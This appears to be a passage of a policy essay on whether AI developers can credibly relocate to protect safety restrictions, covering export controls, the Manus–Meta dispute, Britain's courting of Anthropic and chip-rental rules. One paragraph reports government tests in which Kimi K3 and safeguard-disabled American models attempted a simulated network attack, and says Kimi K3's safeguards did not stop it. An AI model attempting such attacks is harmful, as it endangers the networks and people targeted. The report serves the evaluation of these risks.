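Weights are the easiest part to move, and the standing export control on them has been removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that it applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration declined to enforce the framework and formally removed most of it in November 2026, including the category for weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). But the 2018 export statute is still in force, and in June the Commerce Department used it to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by letter. A developer that announced a move could receive a similar letter before it had copied any weights.

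Washington has more control over chips. The November rule kept the foreign direct product rule in force worldwide for advanced chips, so a chip made in Taiwan is still subject to US export rules in a British data center. A developer that left the United States would also struggle to find enough chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, at $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI, so a developer that did not want to go to China would be competing for part of the remaining 10 percent.

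### Manus in Singapore

Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users, had much less to move than a developer of large models. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025, the parent turned Manus into a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, says this is common among Chinese startups that want foreign capital and looser rules on data, investment and exports.

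The first official scrutiny came after Meta had completed its purchase of Manus, in late December 2025, for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry commented on the deal on January 8, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). In March, officials called Manus's two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026). On April 27, China's economic planning agency blocked the acquisition and told the companies to unwind it. Gordon (2026) pointed out in *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal* that it was not clear how Meta could do so.

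Zhou thinks the regulators disregarded the Singapore headquarters because Manus's engineers had built its core technology in China, and its founders and much of its data still had close ties there. He adds that Chinese export rules may have required approval before the technology went to a foreign buyer. This is a lawyer's reading of a very short official notice, but the outcome supports it, since Meta complied even though it had already absorbed Manus's staff in Singapore. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, which gave it a separate reason to comply.

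Manus survived the order. In October 2026 its parent company, independent again, raised more than $500 million from investors including Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. Its annualized revenue had risen from $100 million at the time of the sale to about $500 million in June. The company was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which would prepare it for a share sale in Hong Kong and partly reverse its move.

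Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, concluded that "if you start in China, you stay in China", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*. That is a little overstated, since Manus worked from Singapore for months without public objection. Beijing seems to have tolerated the move until a rival country stood to gain from it. The dispute was about ownership, not a safety norm, but a government that can keep a company's founders from going home could also use that power to make them drop a safety restriction.

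The US government has more leverage over AI developers through chips and licenses than through control over people. Officials can't normally use a business deal as grounds to stop citizens from leaving the country, and a developer could challenge any attempt in court.

### Britain's approach to Anthropic

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic won its first injunction, the British government tried to persuade the company to expand in London. According to City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash*, staff at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had drafted proposals ranging from a bigger office to a second stock market listing, with support from the prime minister's office. They planned to present the proposals to Amodei when he visited in late May. Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain, as AI News reported, and the former prime minister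 Rishi Sunak was a senior adviser.

Britain made these offers without any commitment from Anthropic, and accepting them would not have taken the company out of American jurisdiction. It would still be an American company if it had a large London office, and a second listing would add British disclosure rules to the American ones. Anthropic filed with US regulators in October to sell shares, though this doesn't rule out a later London listing.

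The June export order shows that a foreign office gives a developer little protection. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so a bigger London office would mostly have added people who could not lawfully use the company's newest models. A second letter two weeks later exempted the foreign staff for Mythos 5, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, but the Commerce Department chose the timing.

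The British offer could still make a safety norm easier to keep. AI News noted that a London listing would give Anthropic access to European institutional investors, who may worry less about the Pentagon than American ones do. A large London staff would also make a later move less disruptive. But the offer required little of Britain, and the published accounts mention no promise that the British military would accept the limits the Pentagon rejected.

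### Chinese developers that rent chips abroad

A developer can stay where it is and move only its computing. Chinese developers have done this because US rules keep the most advanced chips out of China. They could rent chips in a data center that somebody else owned. They can't avoid the rules by opening a foreign subsidiary, because the license requirement depends on where a company's headquarters or ultimate parent is located, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) restated in May.

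The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this rental from November 19, 2026. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data center needs a license if they know the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the center takes on such customers later. It exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks.

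Morrison Foerster reports the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

That is less than 1 percent of a 100,000-chip cluster, and the number is lower with newer chips. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centers that share work over a network.

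Data centers that already serve Chinese developers on this scale have until mid-February 2027 to get a license. The bureau will judge applications case by case, so some data centers may continue serving them. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. The rule also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies with an American headquarters or parent that meet reporting rules. An American developer that moved its headquarters abroad would lose this exemption, making some of its computing power harder to get.

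A Chinese developer can rent chips abroad only as long as the US government allows it. The licensing rule gives the developer no reason to adopt a safety norm, because a data center needs the same license however careful the developer is. US officials could change this by approving licenses for developers that, for example, refuse military customers, though they would have trouble checking whether developers complied.

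A Chinese developer could try to escape the rule by moving its headquarters and parent company out of China. After the Manus case, the developer's founders would have to expect the Chinese government to scrutinize the move.

If the rule slows Chinese developers, it could help safety norms last longer elsewhere. In the earlier invented example, rivals closed the supplier's quality lead by 20 a year, and the restriction lasted eighteen months. If they closed it by 10 a year, the restriction would last three years.

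### What allies did after losing American models

When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, businesses in allied countries lost access through every cloud platform at once, because the order applied to the developer, not the platforms. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and could still deny it in a crisis, so Europe paid for its own system, Galileo, despite being a US ally.

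Much of the spending on domestic AI began before June, so the order can't have caused it. The United Arab Emirates had reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024. The European Union was already planning four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each. Even five together would hold fewer chips than SpaceX's Colossus 2 site, which has about 550,000.

Europe would also have to import its chips under American export rules. In an index of national AI projects by the think tank CNAS, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, about 70 percent of projects involved a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on cooperation with China in return for American chips. National AI projects give governments more control over where their data is stored and who runs the servers, but the United States can still cut off future chip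 shipments.

Most countries have the cheaper option of running an open-weight model on their own hardware. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, versus billions to train a frontier model. They advise governments to keep copies of the weights, because the US government was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models in July 2026. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and other companies defended open models that month, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite in Washington. Both would benefit commercially from such limits, but a developer that restricts its models also has a safety reason to worry about rivals that can't enforce any restrictions.

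Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shows what this option offers. British and American government testers found in July that it reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found those models less useful for attacks than these figures suggest. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

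### A refuge or a permissive supplier

Allied countries are more useful to a careful developer as customers than as a place to relocate, because they don't yet have the spare computing power to host a company of Anthropic's size. A developer that sells widely in Europe and Asia can more easily survive a boycott by American defense contractors. But the June order cut off those sales, so relying on foreign revenue exposes a developer to a different form of American coercion.

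The allied response benefits buyers more than developers. A ministry that has built a system to run open-weight models, even if only to guard against another cutoff, can also use it for tasks an American developer forbids. Some ministries will set limits of their own, but each can choose whether to do so. An American order meant to strengthen one developer's safeguards may therefore have increased demand for models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

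The effect is probably small so far. The best closed models are still well ahead on hard tasks, and Fable 5 was available again within three weeks. Repeated cutoffs would give allies a much stronger reason to accept a weaker model.

### Who can credibly threaten to leave

A developer's threat to leave is credible only if leaving would cost it less than giving in. In the earlier example, the restriction was worth 300 to the developer. If moving abroad cost more than that, the developer would do better to drop the restriction, and a government that knew this could ignore the threat.

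Small software companies can often meet this condition. RSA needed only two programmers in Brisbane to sell strong encryption abroad, and Manus could move because it ran on other companies' models. An open-weight developer has already released its model worldwide. But these companies often have few norms to protect. A company that uses someone else's model depends on the restrictions its developer set. Open-weight developers can't enforce restrictions on how people use their models. The big American developers have more norms that a government might want removed, but they depend on American chips, data centers and customers.

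AI companies' staff are more mobile than the companies themselves. A government that wants the next version of a model needs the people who will train it, and they may be harder to replace than before. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures from Stanford's AI Index showing that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. The figure counts arrivals, so it doesn't show that researchers are leaving. If engineers did leave because their company dropped a restriction, their departure would hurt the company first and the government later.

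Developers can threaten to leave a market more credibly than they can threaten to leave their home country, and they have used the threat of leaving a market to oppose regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, then withdrew the remark within days. Such threats put pressure on governments that want more safeguards.

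A developer's threat to relocate can sway a government that wants fewer safety restrictions only if losing the developer would matter to officials. The Pentagon quickly found other suppliers, so threatening to move to London would have added little to Anthropic's refusal. Officials who wanted Mythos would have taken the threat more seriously, but they would also have had more reason to stop the model's weights from leaving the country.
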